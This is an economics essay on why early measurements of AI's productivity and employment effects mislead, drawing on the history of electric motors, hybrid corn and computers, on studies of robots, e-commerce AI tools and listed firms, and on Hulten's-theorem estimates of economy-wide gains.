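The measured effect of AI on the insurer depends heavily on the year of the study. In year 2 AI seems to have cut productivity by 10%, and in year 4 it seems to have raised it by 20%. The year-2 figure understates what AI will do for the insurer, while the year-4 figure overstates what a rival would gain by buying the same software without also spending 20 person-years preparing for it.

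The same timing problem affects the whole economy. Suppose 50 of 100 equal-sized firms have adopted AI the way the insurer did. Ten started early and now produce 20% more, while the other 40 are still building and produce 10% less. The measured effect on adopters averages −4%, so the economy-wide effect is −2%. Two years later, all 50 produce 20% more and the economy-wide effect is +10%. A forecaster who multiplied the leaders' 20% by the half of firms that had adopted would have predicted +10%, which was 12 points too high at first and correct two years later.

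That assumes the 40 latecomers do the building. If they only buy the chatbot subscription, they avoid the dip and gain about 4% each, and the economy-wide effect stays below 4%.

Headcount can mislead in a similar way. If the insurer settles 100,000 claims every year and hires ten extra people for the building work, it employs 110 in years 1 and 2 but needs only 84 from year 3. Someone who studied only the first two years would conclude that AI creates jobs. Some of the hiring at Ramp's heavy spenders could be for this kind of temporary work, though nobody has checked. Employment at the factories followed the opposite pattern. McElheran and colleagues estimate that AI reduced it at first, but between 2017 and 2021 it grew 0.8% more at firms that used more AI, while the whole sector shrank by 1.5%.

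### Can followers buy the changes ready-made?

McElheran told MIT Sloan that "AI isn't plug-and-play," but software companies now try to sell products that are. An insurer could buy a claims system that already reads old scans, limits what the AI may open and picks payments for spot checks. The vendor works out the new process once and sells it to hundreds of insurers, much as an online marketplace can build AI into the tools its sellers already use. Because the insurer pays for the process on an invoice, more of the investment shows up in its accounts.

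Better models also help followers. An AI agent can do much of the record cleaning that the ten handlers did in the example, so the building phase could take months instead of two years. McElheran and colleagues expect early losses to shrink as the technology matures and more firms learn how to use it.

But software can't supply everything on the insurer's list. A vendor can offer a rule for spot checks, but managers still have to accept it, and handlers have to learn when to distrust a draft. If a firm drops effective routines to fit a standard product, it may even suffer the damage seen in the older factories. Schubert argues that whether a firm should adopt generative AI depends partly on how productive the process it would replace already is. On that reasoning, a well-run firm has more to lose from a standard product than a badly run one.

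The J-curve theory suggests a test. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that if a general-purpose technology needed no complementary changes, it would raise output immediately and measurably. Researchers could therefore follow firms that bought the same packaged product in different years, and record its price and the hours their staff spent installing it. If later buyers can get the complementary changes ready-made, firms that buy in 2027 should show little or no dip, match the early buyers' gains within months and spend far fewer hours on installation. Firms more than 25 years old would be the most informative buyers, because the earlier kind of AI hurt them the most.

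## How long did earlier technologies take to spread beyond the leaders?

A forecast for the whole economy must include when the gains will arrive. If half the economy eventually matches the insurer's 20% gain, total output will rise by 10%, but that could happen by 2031 or by 2056. Earlier technologies give some indication of which is more likely. Electric motors took 36 years after their first use in a factory to supply half the power for American factory machinery. Hybrid corn took over the best corn land much faster, but it reached poorer land late and never fully covered it.

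### Electric motors

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and factories probably began using it to drive machinery a year later, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). In a typical factory of the time, one steam engine or water wheel turned iron shafts that ran along the ceilings, and leather belts carried the motion to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop work in the whole building.

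The first factories to adopt electricity replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895, two motors in the basement of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,700 looms this way. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but the weaving did not change.

Around 1900, steam still provided about 80% of the capacity for driving factory machinery. Electric motors provided less than 5%, according to a 1990 article by the economic historian Paul David, which Pethokoukis (2023) quotes in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. Electricity's share passed 50% around 1919 and was nearly 80% in 1929, as David and Wright (2003) show in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*.

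The large productivity gains came only in the 1920s. By Devine's figures, output per hour in manufacturing rose 12% between 1909 and 1919 and 72% over the next ten years. By then, factories were giving each machine its own electric motor. Without overhead shafts, they could use lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and change one department without stopping the others.

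David gives several reasons for the delay. Replacing a steam-powered plant that still worked was unprofitable. Few architects and engineers knew how to design the new kind of factory, and they could learn only by building many of them. Power from the regional utilities did not become much cheaper until after about 1914.

An economist who studied the leading factories in 1895 would have measured a modest improvement in how they got their power, and would have badly underestimated what electricity would do by 1929. An economist who studied factories in the 1920s could have made the opposite mistake and credited electricity with too much, because other things were changing too. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept workers longer. David and Wright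 attribute the surge in productivity to the combination of electricity and these changes in the labor market.

Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 manufacturing industry groups, but gains were much smaller outside manufacturing. Between 1919 and 1929, total factor productivity rose about 76% in manufacturing, 22% in the private economy as a whole and 14% on farms. Even for this highly successful technology, a forecaster who applied manufacturing's gain to the whole economy would have predicted more than three times the actual increase.

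### Hybrid corn

US farmers began planting hybrid corn, which Suri also studied in Kenya, commercially in the early 1930s. It yielded about 15% to 20% more than the older American varieties. *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957) fitted a curve to its spread in each state and in smaller districts, and *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) explained the results for a general audience.

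Almost everywhere, the share of corn land planted with hybrids followed an S-shape, rising slowly at first, fastest around the midpoint, and slowly again as it levelled off. The usual formula is

share at time t = K / (1 + e^−(a + b × t))

K is the ceiling where the curve levels off, b is the speed, and a sets the starting date. The share takes four years to go from 12% to 88% of its ceiling when b is 1, and eight years when b is 0.5.

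Rapid growth among the first adopters is weak evidence about how many other firms will follow, because S-curves with very different ceilings can look almost the same early on. Suppose 10% of firms use a tool in year 0 and 18% in year 2. Curves with ceilings of 30% and 90% both fit these numbers, and they give 13.9% and 13.5% for year 1. By year 10, the first curve has reached about 30% and the second 72%.

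Griliches found that profit explained most of the regional differences in all three numbers.

- **Start.** Hybrids reached 10% of corn land in parts of Iowa in 1936, but not until after 1948 in parts of Alabama and Georgia. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each growing region, and seed companies went first to the places where they could sell most seed.
- **Speed.** The percentage gain in yield was similar everywhere, but 15% of a 50-bushel acre is 7.5 bushels and 15% of a 20-bushel acre is 3. Farmers with better land, and more of it, had more to gain and switched faster.
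- **Ceiling.** By 1959 nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt was hybrid. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, the share had levelled off at roughly 30% to 60%, because the seed didn't pay on poor land without irrigation.

Southern farmers seemed slow to adopt hybrid corn because for years nobody sold seed that suited their land. Some firms that seem to lag in AI may also lack suitable products. A funeral home, for example, may find no AI tool designed for its work, while a software company can choose among several coding agents.

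Hardly any farmers planted only hybrid seed in the first year. Most tried it on a small part of their land and expanded after seeing the harvest. The share of farmers who had tried hybrid seed was therefore much higher than the share of land planted with it, much as the share of firms using AI is now higher than the share of work that AI does.

### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Offices had been buying computers for years, but productivity growth was still slow.

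David's 1990 article proposed that computers were following the same path as electricity. In 1900, Edison's lamp and first generating stations were about 20 years old, and their effect on productivity was still two decades away. In 1990, the microprocessor was also about 20 years old. The comparison turned out to be a good one. According to *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* (Hazan, 2026), US productivity growth rose from 1.4% a year to 2.7% in 1995–2005. Ten years of that extra growth leaves output per hour about 14% higher than it would have been.

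The surge then faded, and it was largely confined to the United States, a point Hazan takes from the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey. Much of the surge came from the industries that made computers and chips, and from a few that used them heavily, such as wholesale, retail and finance.

David and Wright compare the eras using the economist Arnold Harberger's two patterns of productivity growth. Growth can be even, like a loaf rising with yeast, or scattered, like mushrooms popping up. American factories in the 1920s fit the yeast pattern, and American industry in the 1970s and 1980s fits the mushroom pattern. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, likewise conclude that firms and households adopted electricity more broadly than information technology, though they consider information technology more revolutionary.

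If AI raises productivity broadly across industries, results in one industry can tell forecasters a lot about another. If the gains are concentrated in a few industries, results at software companies may be as poor a guide to hospitals as chip makers' results were in 1999. The small gains and outright losses at firms outside software so far look more like the concentrated pattern, but electricity's gains would also have looked concentrated in 1900, before they spread widely.

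### Having a technology and using it

An S-curve usually tracks how many people have adopted a technology, not how much they use it. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, finds that a technology's spread no longer follows an S-curve once the data include how much people use it. Use can keep growing long after everyone has access.

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended this work to 25 technologies from the past two centuries. For each country and technology, they estimated how long the technology took to arrive and how intensively people then used it.

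New technologies have been reaching poor countries with less and less delay, but the gap in how intensively countries use them has widened. Non-Western countries used the average technology about half as intensively as Western ones. Comin and Mestieri calculate that these two trends account for about three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and non-Western countries from 1820 to 2000. In the twentieth century, the difference in intensity mattered more than the difference in arrival times.

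In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo applied the same method to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones. The table gives their averages across countries.

| Technology | Invented | Delay before it arrived | Intensity of use (advanced economies = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years | 24% |
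| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 44% |

(The original gives intensity in logarithms, which the table converts. The method allows for differences in national income.)

The internet reached developing countries more than 40 years faster than electricity did, but the average intensity of its use there is no closer to the level in advanced economies. Fink and colleagues find that developing countries have caught up in intensity for 2G to 4G mobile networks. However, the data for those networks are counts of people living within range of a signal, which measure availability more than use.

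These figures compare countries, which can't be bought out or go bankrupt as lagging firms can, but a similar gap has opened between firms. In *The Best versus the Rest* (2016), Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, then economists at the OECD, found that the most productive firms in each industry pulled away from the others after 2000, most of all in services. They suggest that new methods were spreading from the leaders less readily than before. The widening gap shows that followers can have access to the same software and equipment for years without getting any closer to the leaders. It doesn't show that the same firms stayed ahead, because the leading group is redrawn every year, like OpenAI's list of frontier firms.

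If AI follows this pattern, nearly all firms could be using it while most still cannot match the leaders' results.

### Why AI could spread faster

ChatGPT had users in almost every country within days of its release, whereas the telegraph and the car took around four decades to spread around the world, according to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026). WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, attributes ChatGPT's speed to existing infrastructure, since a language model needs only the internet, while an electric car needs charging stations.

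AI has also spread quickly within countries. In the US, about 40% of employees said they used it at work in 2025, twice the share two years earlier (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, 2025). The report also cites a 2024 comparison by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, in which AI took two years to reach a level of adoption that took the internet about five. Most American homes didn't have a personal computer until 20 years after the first mass-market one came out in 1981.

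Those comparisons make AI's spread look somewhat more impressive than it is, because people needed a computer and a connection before they could use a chatbot, and both had taken decades to spread. Buying a $2,000 machine in 1985 was also a bigger decision than opening a free website. Still, AI's low price is a reason to expect faster adoption. Griliches cites a study of industrial innovations, such as diesel locomotives and continuous mining machines, in which profitability and the size of the initial investment explained most of the differences in how fast firms adopted them. By that rule, a subscription that costs less than a worker's phone bill should spread very fast.

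AI may also help firms learn to use it. Factories had to wait for engineers who understood electric motors. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with the observation that AI could now do part of the work of applying a new technology in a new setting, which skilled people did in the past.

### Why it could still take a long time

These arguments are stronger for trying AI than for using it intensively. Most firms use it for a few tasks, mostly writing and looking things up. Appel and colleagues measured each country's Claude use relative to its working-age population. Use in Singapore was 4.6 times what population alone would predict, and use in Nigeria was 0.2 times, a 23-fold difference within three years of chatbots becoming popular. These figures cover only one company's product, and another chatbot may be more popular in Nigeria, but they resemble the telephone's pattern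 more than the "within days" figure does.

Companies that want more than drafting help also have to give the AI information about their business. Appel and colleagues conclude from business use of Anthropic's models that some firms may first need to do costly work to modernise their data. This work is the slow part of the insurer's project, and it doesn't go faster when the technology arrives sooner.

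People can quickly start using a tool more intensively once they trust it. The share of Claude conversations in which users handed over a complete task rose from 27% to 39% in about eight months. Some of the rise may come from a change in who was using Claude. Anthropic had also switched to a newer model to classify the conversations, and when it reclassified the later data with the older model, the increase was smaller but still large.

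The historical cases suggest that some uses of AI will spread faster than others. A chatbot that drafts letters resembles hybrid seed, which farmers could plant in the same fields with the same equipment, a few acres at a time. An agent that handles a claim from start to finish resembles the motor on each machine, which brought its full benefit only in a factory laid out around it. Drafting help could reach nearly every office within a few years. Redesigned work will probably take much longer, though 40 years seems too pessimistic, because a firm can change its procedures without rebuilding its workplace.

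### Late adopters get a better technology

The motors that British and Japanese factories installed in the 1920s and 1930s were better than the ones at Taftville. Late adopters of AI will also start with better tools than today's leaders had.

Comin and Mestieri model each technology as a series of vintages, each more productive than the last. If the productivity of the newest vintage grows at a rate g, a firm that starts k years later begins with a tool that is e^(g × k) times as productive. AI models improve noticeably within a year, while electric motors and computers improved over decades, so the same delay makes a bigger difference for AI.

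Suppose the leaders gain 10% from AI in 2026, and other firms would gain only 5% because their work suits it half as well. The gain that firms adopting in 2030 can expect depends on how fast the technology improves:

| Growth per year in what AI can add | Gain for firms that adopt in 2030 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 40% | 19% |

If AI tools improve by 20% a year, the leaders' 2026 gain happens to match the latecomers' gain, because the overestimate from studying unusually suitable firms cancels the underestimate from studying an old tool. If they improve by 40% a year, the leaders' gain is too low a forecast by almost half. Nobody has measured this rate of improvement in terms of firms' output. Developers' output jumped after a stronger coding model came out in November 2025, which suggests that the rate is well above zero in software, but a large improvement on tests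 may bring a much smaller improvement in finished work.

Followers may also gain in ways the leaders could not. In Japan, most small weaving workshops still used hand looms because steam engines had been too expensive. Small electric motors let them mechanise for the first time, while large mills only replaced one source of power with another. By 1930, Japan had switched to electricity more completely than the US, though it had borrowed the technology. AI might similarly help a five-person firm that never had a lawyer or a data analyst. A large bank with hundreds of both would gain less from the same tool, and most of the best evidence on AI comes from large companies.

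Adopting a technology as widely as the leaders does not guarantee the same productivity gains. By the late 1930s British factories were about as electrified as American ones, but total factor productivity in British manufacturing had grown 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, compared with more than 5% in the US in the 1920s. David and Wright think American firms had more practice adjusting to high wages, and American schools were producing more workers who could learn new routines quickly.

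Rapid improvement in AI models could also delay adoption. A firm that reorganises around this year's models may have to redo part of the work when better ones arrive, just as factories that had bought one motor for each group of machines later replaced those motors with one for each machine. Some managers will reasonably decide to wait, especially if the reorganisation costs far more than the software. A forecast for 2030 that raises the expected gain because the models will be better should also allow for fewer firms having reorganised by then.

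## Do adopting firms grow at their rivals' expense?

Part of an adopting firm's growth may come from customers who would otherwise have bought from its rivals. Economists call this business stealing, although it is ordinary competition. Because of it, a forecaster could get the economy-wide total wrong even if they knew how much AI helps the leaders, how much it will help later adopters and when those adopters will start.

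Suppose an industry has 1,000 jobs, 200 of them at firms that adopt AI. The adopters cut their prices, win customers and grow 10%, to 220 jobs. Their rivals lose some of those customers and shrink 2.5%, from 800 jobs to 780, so the industry still has 1,000 jobs.

A study comparing the two groups would report a gain of 12.5 percentage points. Applying that gain to the adopters' 200 jobs gives a forecast of 25 extra jobs, and applying it to the whole industry gives 125. A forecaster who used the adopters' actual growth of 10% but ignored their rivals would still predict 20 extra jobs, when the industry gained none. Correcting the forecast requires knowing that the rivals shrank by 2.5%. The Ramp and Danish employment results don't include an equivalent figure, since both compare adopters with other firms whose sales the adopters may have affected.

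Industry output can still rise when jobs only move between firms. If each worker produces $120,000 a year at the adopters and $100,000 at their rivals, moving 20 jobs to the adopters adds $400,000 to the industry's output. That is an increase of about 0.4%, far smaller than the adopters' 10% growth.

### Robots in French factories

Firms that buy industrial robots usually become more productive and hire more people, according to studies from five countries that Acemoglu (2025) cites in a paper on robots in the Netherlands. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) also looked at what happened to their competitors.

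Of the 55,390 French manufacturers studied between 2010 and 2015, only 598 bought robots, but these tended to be the larger firms in their industries and together had 20% of the jobs. Total hours worked grew 10.9% more at the robot buyers than at otherwise similar firms in the same industry.

To measure the effect on rivals, Acemoglu and colleagues calculated how much each firm competed with robot buyers. A firm that makes 60% of its sales in an industry where robot buyers have half the market, and the rest in an industry with no robots, would score 30%. They then compared firms with the same main industry but different sales in others. For each 10-point increase in this score, employment fell 2.5%, with a margin of error that puts the fall between about 0.4% and 4.6%.

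| Contribution to employment in an average industry | Change |
|---|---|
| Growth at robot buyers | +0.7% |
| Losses at their competitors | −3.9% |
| Total | −3.2% |

A forecaster who multiplied the 10.9% by the robot buyers' share of jobs would have predicted a 2.2% rise in employment. Even the buyers' own contribution was only 0.7%, because the 10.9% is an average that weights every firm equally, and large buyers grew less than small ones. When Acemoglu and colleagues weighted firms by size and accounted for competition, buyers grew 3.5%.

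The direction of the total is more believable than its size. With broader industry categories, the estimated loss shrinks to 1.2%. Comparing whole industries instead of individual firms gives losses of 1.4% to 2.9%, none of them clearly different from zero. Counting every firm equally would turn the total into a gain of about 0.5%, but that weighting is wrong for counting jobs.

Price data support the explanation that robot buyers won customers by lowering their prices. Exporters that bought robots cut their export prices by roughly 1% to 6% relative to other exporters, although only the larger estimates are statistically significant.

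Other countries show a similar pattern. VoxEU's *Robots and firms* reports that Spanish firms using robots increased employment by about 10%, while firms without robots lost a significant number of jobs. *Robots and Work* found that between 2010 and 2022, employment at US manufacturing plants that adopted robots rose 15% relative to similar plants that did not. Job losses at non-adopters offset these gains, so industry-wide employment barely changed, much as in the 1,000-job example.

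### When the rivals are abroad

A second French study, *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2020), reached a more optimistic conclusion. It covered 1995 to 2017 and a wider range of equipment, including conveyors and computer-controlled machine tools as well as robots.

Firms often buy machines when business is already good, so Aghion and colleagues looked for investments with another cause. Many French manufacturers import machines from the same foreign suppliers for years. If a firm's usual supplier starts making better machines, the firm has a reason to automate that is unrelated to its own sales. A 1% increase in automation for this reason raised the firm's employment by about 0.4%, and its competitors' employment fell.

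But total employment in the industry rose too, by about 0.9% for each 1% increase in automation, or 0.6% excluding firms that opened or closed. The increase came only from industries with above-average competition from imports. A French maker of kitchen taps that cuts its costs may take orders from a factory in Italy, so French jobs increase. In an industry with few imports, a firm that cuts its costs takes orders mostly from other French firms.

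Both French studies found business stealing, but they disagree about the total, partly because they studied different machines. Robots replace production workers more directly than most factory equipment does, which may be why the robot study found a loss. The second study also gives a reason to specify which economy an AI forecast covers. If American software companies use AI to win customers from European ones, their growth is a gain for the US, but a forecast for the world has to subtract the European losses.

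### How strongly buyers respond to lower prices

Whether AI increases or reduces employment depends above all on how much more people buy when prices fall. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls 1%.

Suppose AI raises output per worker by 10%, wages are the only cost, and firms pass the whole saving on to customers. The price falls 9%, and employment changes by a factor of

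1.1^(ε − 1)

where ε is the elasticity of demand.

| Elasticity (ε) | Change in sales volume | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +5% | −5% |
| 1 | +10% | 0 |
| 2 | +21% | +10% |
| 4 | +46% | +33% |

Jobs grow only if the elasticity of demand is above 1, and it can be far higher for one firm than for its industry. If one removal company cuts its price by 9%, people who were already planning to move switch to it from other companies. If every removal company does the same, hardly anyone moves house more often. The first company to adopt might therefore have an elasticity of 4 and add 33% more jobs, while the industry has an elasticity of 0.5 and loses 5% of its jobs once all its firms have adopted. A study of the first company would correctly measure the technology's effect on that company, but not the effect of the same technology on the industry.

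Aghion and colleagues explain their result the same way. Consumers switch easily between similar products, including foreign ones, but much less easily between industries. In an industry with no foreign competition, prices would have had to fall much more than they did to explain the rise in sales.

Real firms need an even stronger response from buyers to keep employment constant, because wages are only part of their costs. If wages are 40% of costs, a 10% rise in output per worker cuts the price by only 3.6%, so the elasticity has to be about 2.6. If the firm keeps the saving as profit, its price and sales stay the same, and it needs 9% fewer workers.

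Executives seem to expect output to respond weakly to productivity gains from AI. In the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, they predicted that over the next three years AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and reduce employment by 0.7%. The fall in employment is roughly the difference between the other two figures. But each executive was predicting for one firm, and some may expect to win customers from rivals who expect to win theirs. If so, total output would rise less than predicted and employment would fall more.

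Demand for some creative work responds more strongly to lower prices. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, studied a Chinese platform where customers commission pictures from artists. After an AI image model leaked, prices fell, but orders increased so much that total revenue rose, which implies an elasticity above 1. Some of those customers may have come from other platforms, and demand for pictures for personal use may be unusually sensitive to price.

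Existing producers can lose out even when their market grows. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied an online image marketplace that started to accept AI-generated work. The images on sale and the images people bought both improved in quality and variety, but producers who did not use AI made fewer images.

### Merchants on a Chinese shopping platform

The best evidence on whether AI expands a market or only shifts sales between firms comes from *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026). In 2024, a leading Chinese e-commerce platform built an AI system into the software its merchants use to run their shops. The system writes and edits product listings, reports on daily performance, suggests products and suppliers, and helps with promotions and customer service. After a free month, it costs about $14 a month.

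Barwick and colleagues had records of every merchant's AI use and sales from October 2023 to July 2025. They compared merchants that adopted the system with similar ones that had not, and focused on those with annual sales below about $700,000. Adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6%. Nearly all of this came from a 47.0% increase in orders, and the average order was only about 3% larger. The smallest merchants had the largest percentage gains.

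A gain that large from a $14 subscription raises the question of whether merchants subscribed when they were already planning to expand. Barwick and colleagues confirmed the result with an instrumental variable, the method McElheran and colleagues used for American factories, but that method does not solve the problem of business stealing. Merchants on a platform appear side by side in the same search results, so an adopter's extra order could easily be one that a merchant in the comparison group lost. The 51.6% would then count the same order twice, as a gain for adopters and a loss for the comparison group.

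Barwick and colleagues therefore also looked at whole product categories. They expected AI to matter most where buyers had trouble finding the right product before. Someone looking for a replacement blade for an old fan may give up if no listing names the model. If AI adds the model number, the platform gains a sale that no merchant would otherwise have made. When ten other shops sell the same phone case, a better photograph is more likely to move a sale from one shop to another than to create a new one.

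In the categories where such problems had been worst, more new merchants opened shops, merchants introduced more new products, and existing merchants sold more. Barwick and colleagues conclude that AI expanded these markets and did not merely shift sales from non-adopters to adopters. This is much better evidence than a comparison of merchants, but it is still a comparison of categories. If shoppers spent more on fan blades and less on phone cases, sales of fan blades would grow relative to phone cases even if total sales stayed the same. Some of the extra sales could also have come from other platforms or from ordinary shops, which the platform's records don't cover.

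The effect on jobs is less clear than the effect on sales. Adopters spent less staff time on each order. With 47% more orders, their total staff time would rise unless the time per order fell by more than 32%.

Randomised experiments at a large online retailer have the same limit. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2025) found that four uses of generative AI raised sales by a total of about $5 per customer a year. A larger share of customers bought something, but the average purchase was no bigger. Random assignment shows that AI caused the extra purchases, but not whether those customers would otherwise have bought the same thing from a competitor. The experiments also did not measure how competitors responded.

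### Listed American companies

A firm can replace workers with AI on some tasks and still employ more people if it grows fast enough. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) measures both effects at publicly traded American firms up to 2023. It uses the résumés of employees who build AI systems to infer what each firm used AI for, then matches those uses to the tasks in each occupation.

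The estimates below are for a difference of one standard deviation, and the changes are over five years.

| Difference | Result |
|---|---|
| The firm uses more AI | Revenue grows 9.7 points more and employment 6.8 points more |
| AI can do more of an occupation's tasks on average | The occupation's share of the firm's jobs falls about 14.5% |
| AI's effect falls on a few of the occupation's tasks instead of all of them | The occupation's share of the firm's jobs rises about 7.5% |

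The last row reflects how people spend the time they save. A basic customer service chatbot affects most of what a support worker does, while software that files expense reports takes one chore away from a manager, who can then spend more time on the rest of the job.

Firms that use more AI may differ in other ways, so Hampole and colleagues based these estimates on where each firm usually recruits. State Street hires many graduates of Massachusetts universities, while BNY Mellon, a similar financial company, hires mostly in Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey. If one group of universities later produces more AI specialists, the firm that recruits there can adopt AI more cheaply, for reasons largely unrelated to how well its business is doing.

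Hampole and colleagues found that, within firms, employment in the well-paid occupations most exposed to AI fell about 3% relative to the least exposed. But those occupations are also more common at firms that adopted AI and grew faster. That growth roughly offset the decline, and the occupations' share of total employment rose slightly. Food preparation and serving jobs fell 4.6% in relative terms even though AI could do few of their tasks, largely because their employers rarely adopted AI and so grew more slowly.

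This is good evidence that AI use leads to growth at adopting firms, but it can't show whether that growth added jobs to the economy. Hampole and colleagues acknowledge that they can estimate only relative changes, which is the "missing intercept" problem again. Their method makes gains and losses across occupations add up to zero, so the 4.6% loss for kitchen staff could mean that restaurants cut jobs, or that they added jobs more slowly than banks did. The data exclude private firms, so if a listed bank grew by taking clients from a private one, the study would count the new jobs and miss the lost ones. The data end in 2023, so they mostly describe the AI that firms used before ChatGPT.

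### Prices, wages and jobs elsewhere

Even a complete count of an industry's jobs leaves out changes in the rest of the economy. Suppose insurers use AI to cut 10,000 jobs that cost $100,000 each, and lower their premiums by the full $1 billion. Households now have $1 billion more to spend on restaurants, repairs and holidays, which can pay for roughly as many jobs as the insurers cut. Insurance employment falls, but total employment may hardly change. Some workers may still lose out, since a claims handler in Ohio may not be able to take a hotel job in Florida. Acemoglu and colleagues caution that their 3.2% loss excludes such effects.

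AI can also raise prices. Building data centres takes many chips, and Federal Reserve economists found that prices have risen in the industries that supply data centres, including memory chips (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, 2026). As a result, a cash register maker that has never used AI now pays more for its parts.

Adopting firms can affect firms they don't compete with for customers by changing local wages. If growing adopters offer higher pay to attract staff, a restaurant in the same town has to pay more too, and may hire fewer people. If adopters lay people off, the restaurant can hire at lower wages. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023), in *The local labor market effects of modern manufacturing capital*, found that employment and wages both rose in French areas that invested more in factory equipment, which is closer to the first case.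 The study compares areas with each other, much as other studies compare firms, so the areas that invested more may have grown partly at the expense of others.

Adopters can also help other firms. When AI specialists change jobs, they take what they learned with them. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) followed such moves into 3,502 listed American companies and found that productivity rose at the companies that hired the specialists. A comparison of adopters with other firms would miss this gain, just as it would miss the losses from business stealing. If the specialists joined firms in the comparison group, it would understate AI's benefits.

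Early adopters' gains can shrink as more firms adopt. In a model by Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), AI at first helps large established firms gain market share because they can afford it. As AI becomes more widespread, smaller firms also adopt it and win back some of that share. In the 1,000-job industry, the first adopters might then fall from 220 jobs back towards 200 even though AI is still just as useful to them, and someone studying only those later years could wrongly conclude that AI had stopped working.

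## Do the leaders' gains show up in the whole economy?

National statistics count adopters and their rivals together, so a sale that moves from one firm to another leaves the total unchanged. If AI is making the whole economy more productive, the gain must eventually appear in those statistics. Some economists use the gains at a few workplaces to calculate a national effect. Others survey ordinary firms about what has changed, or look for a break in the trend of the official figures. The calculations range from less than 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points of extra growth a year, and the official figures can't yet narrow that range much.

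### Scaling up a saving

Most of the calculations use Hulten's theorem, published by Charles Hulten in 1978. Under this theorem, when a task gets slightly cheaper, economy-wide productivity rises by the percentage saving on that task multiplied by the task's share of total output. If preparing tax returns makes up 2% of the economy and new software cuts its cost by 10%, the country can produce the same output with 0.2% fewer resources.

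The theorem counts only the resources saved, so it isn't distorted when adopters take customers from other firms. That makes it a better way to estimate economy-wide gains than multiplying adopters' growth by the number of future adopters. But it requires the average saving across all the work in question, and economists mostly have estimates from the few workplaces they could study. It is also exact only for small savings in an economy where prices reflect costs.

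Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to AI:

4.6% of tasks (by value) × 14.4% average cost saving = 0.66% higher total factor productivity after ten years

A gain of 0.66% over a decade is less than 0.07 points a year. In a $30 trillion economy, it would be worth about $200 billion a year by the end of the decade, but it would be too small to notice in the annual growth rate. Acemoglu treats 0.66% as an upper limit because the early studies covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Allowing for harder tasks lowers the estimate to under 0.53%.

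Each of the two numbers is itself a product of two others:

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Share of output that comes from tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | Eloundou and colleagues (2023), who rated which tasks language models could speed up |
| Share of those tasks where using AI would pay | 23% | Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who costed computer vision for US firms |
| Labour saved on a task | 27% | Average of 14% from an early version of the customer-support study and 40% from Noy and Zhang's 2023 writing experiment |
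| Labour's share of the cost of exposed work | About 53% | Acemoglu's estimate (57% in a 2024 draft) |

The 23% figure is the most outdated. It comes from a study of computer vision, which takes far more setup than a chatbot. Using it for a decade also assumes that AI won't get cheaper in that time, but prices have fallen. Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, cite an estimate that better methods make AI models three times more efficient every year.

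The exposure figure is also old, since Eloundou and colleagues made their ratings before AI agents were in common use. Appel and colleagues found that people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of occupations, up from 36% in earlier data. But that count is cumulative across several rounds of data, so it can only rise, and one conversation about a task doesn't make it a large part of anyone's job.

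The 27% could be too low because it comes from tools that helped a person do the work, while an agent that finishes a support chat alone saves all of the labour. It could also be too high, because in software most of the gain in coding disappeared before the product was finished. The 27% also leaves out the cost of the AI. This hardly matters for a $20 subscription, but the company that doubled its pull requests was spending $856 per developer per month. If a developer costs $15,000 a month, the AI adds nearly 6% to that.

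The result depends heavily on the inputs. The next table applies the same formula to alternative values from Aghion and Bunel (2024), *AI and Growth*.

| Assumptions | Exposed | Of those, worth using AI for | Tasks affected | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 19.9% | 23% | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Computing gets 22% cheaper a year | 19.9% | 50% | 10% | 14.4% | 1.4% |
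| And exposure is broader | 60% | 50% | 30% | 14.4% | 4.3% |
| And each task saves more (Aghion and Bunel's main estimate) | 60% | 50% | 30% | 22.8% | 6.8% |
| Aghion and Bunel's highest values | 68% | 80% | 54% | 22.8% | 12.4% |

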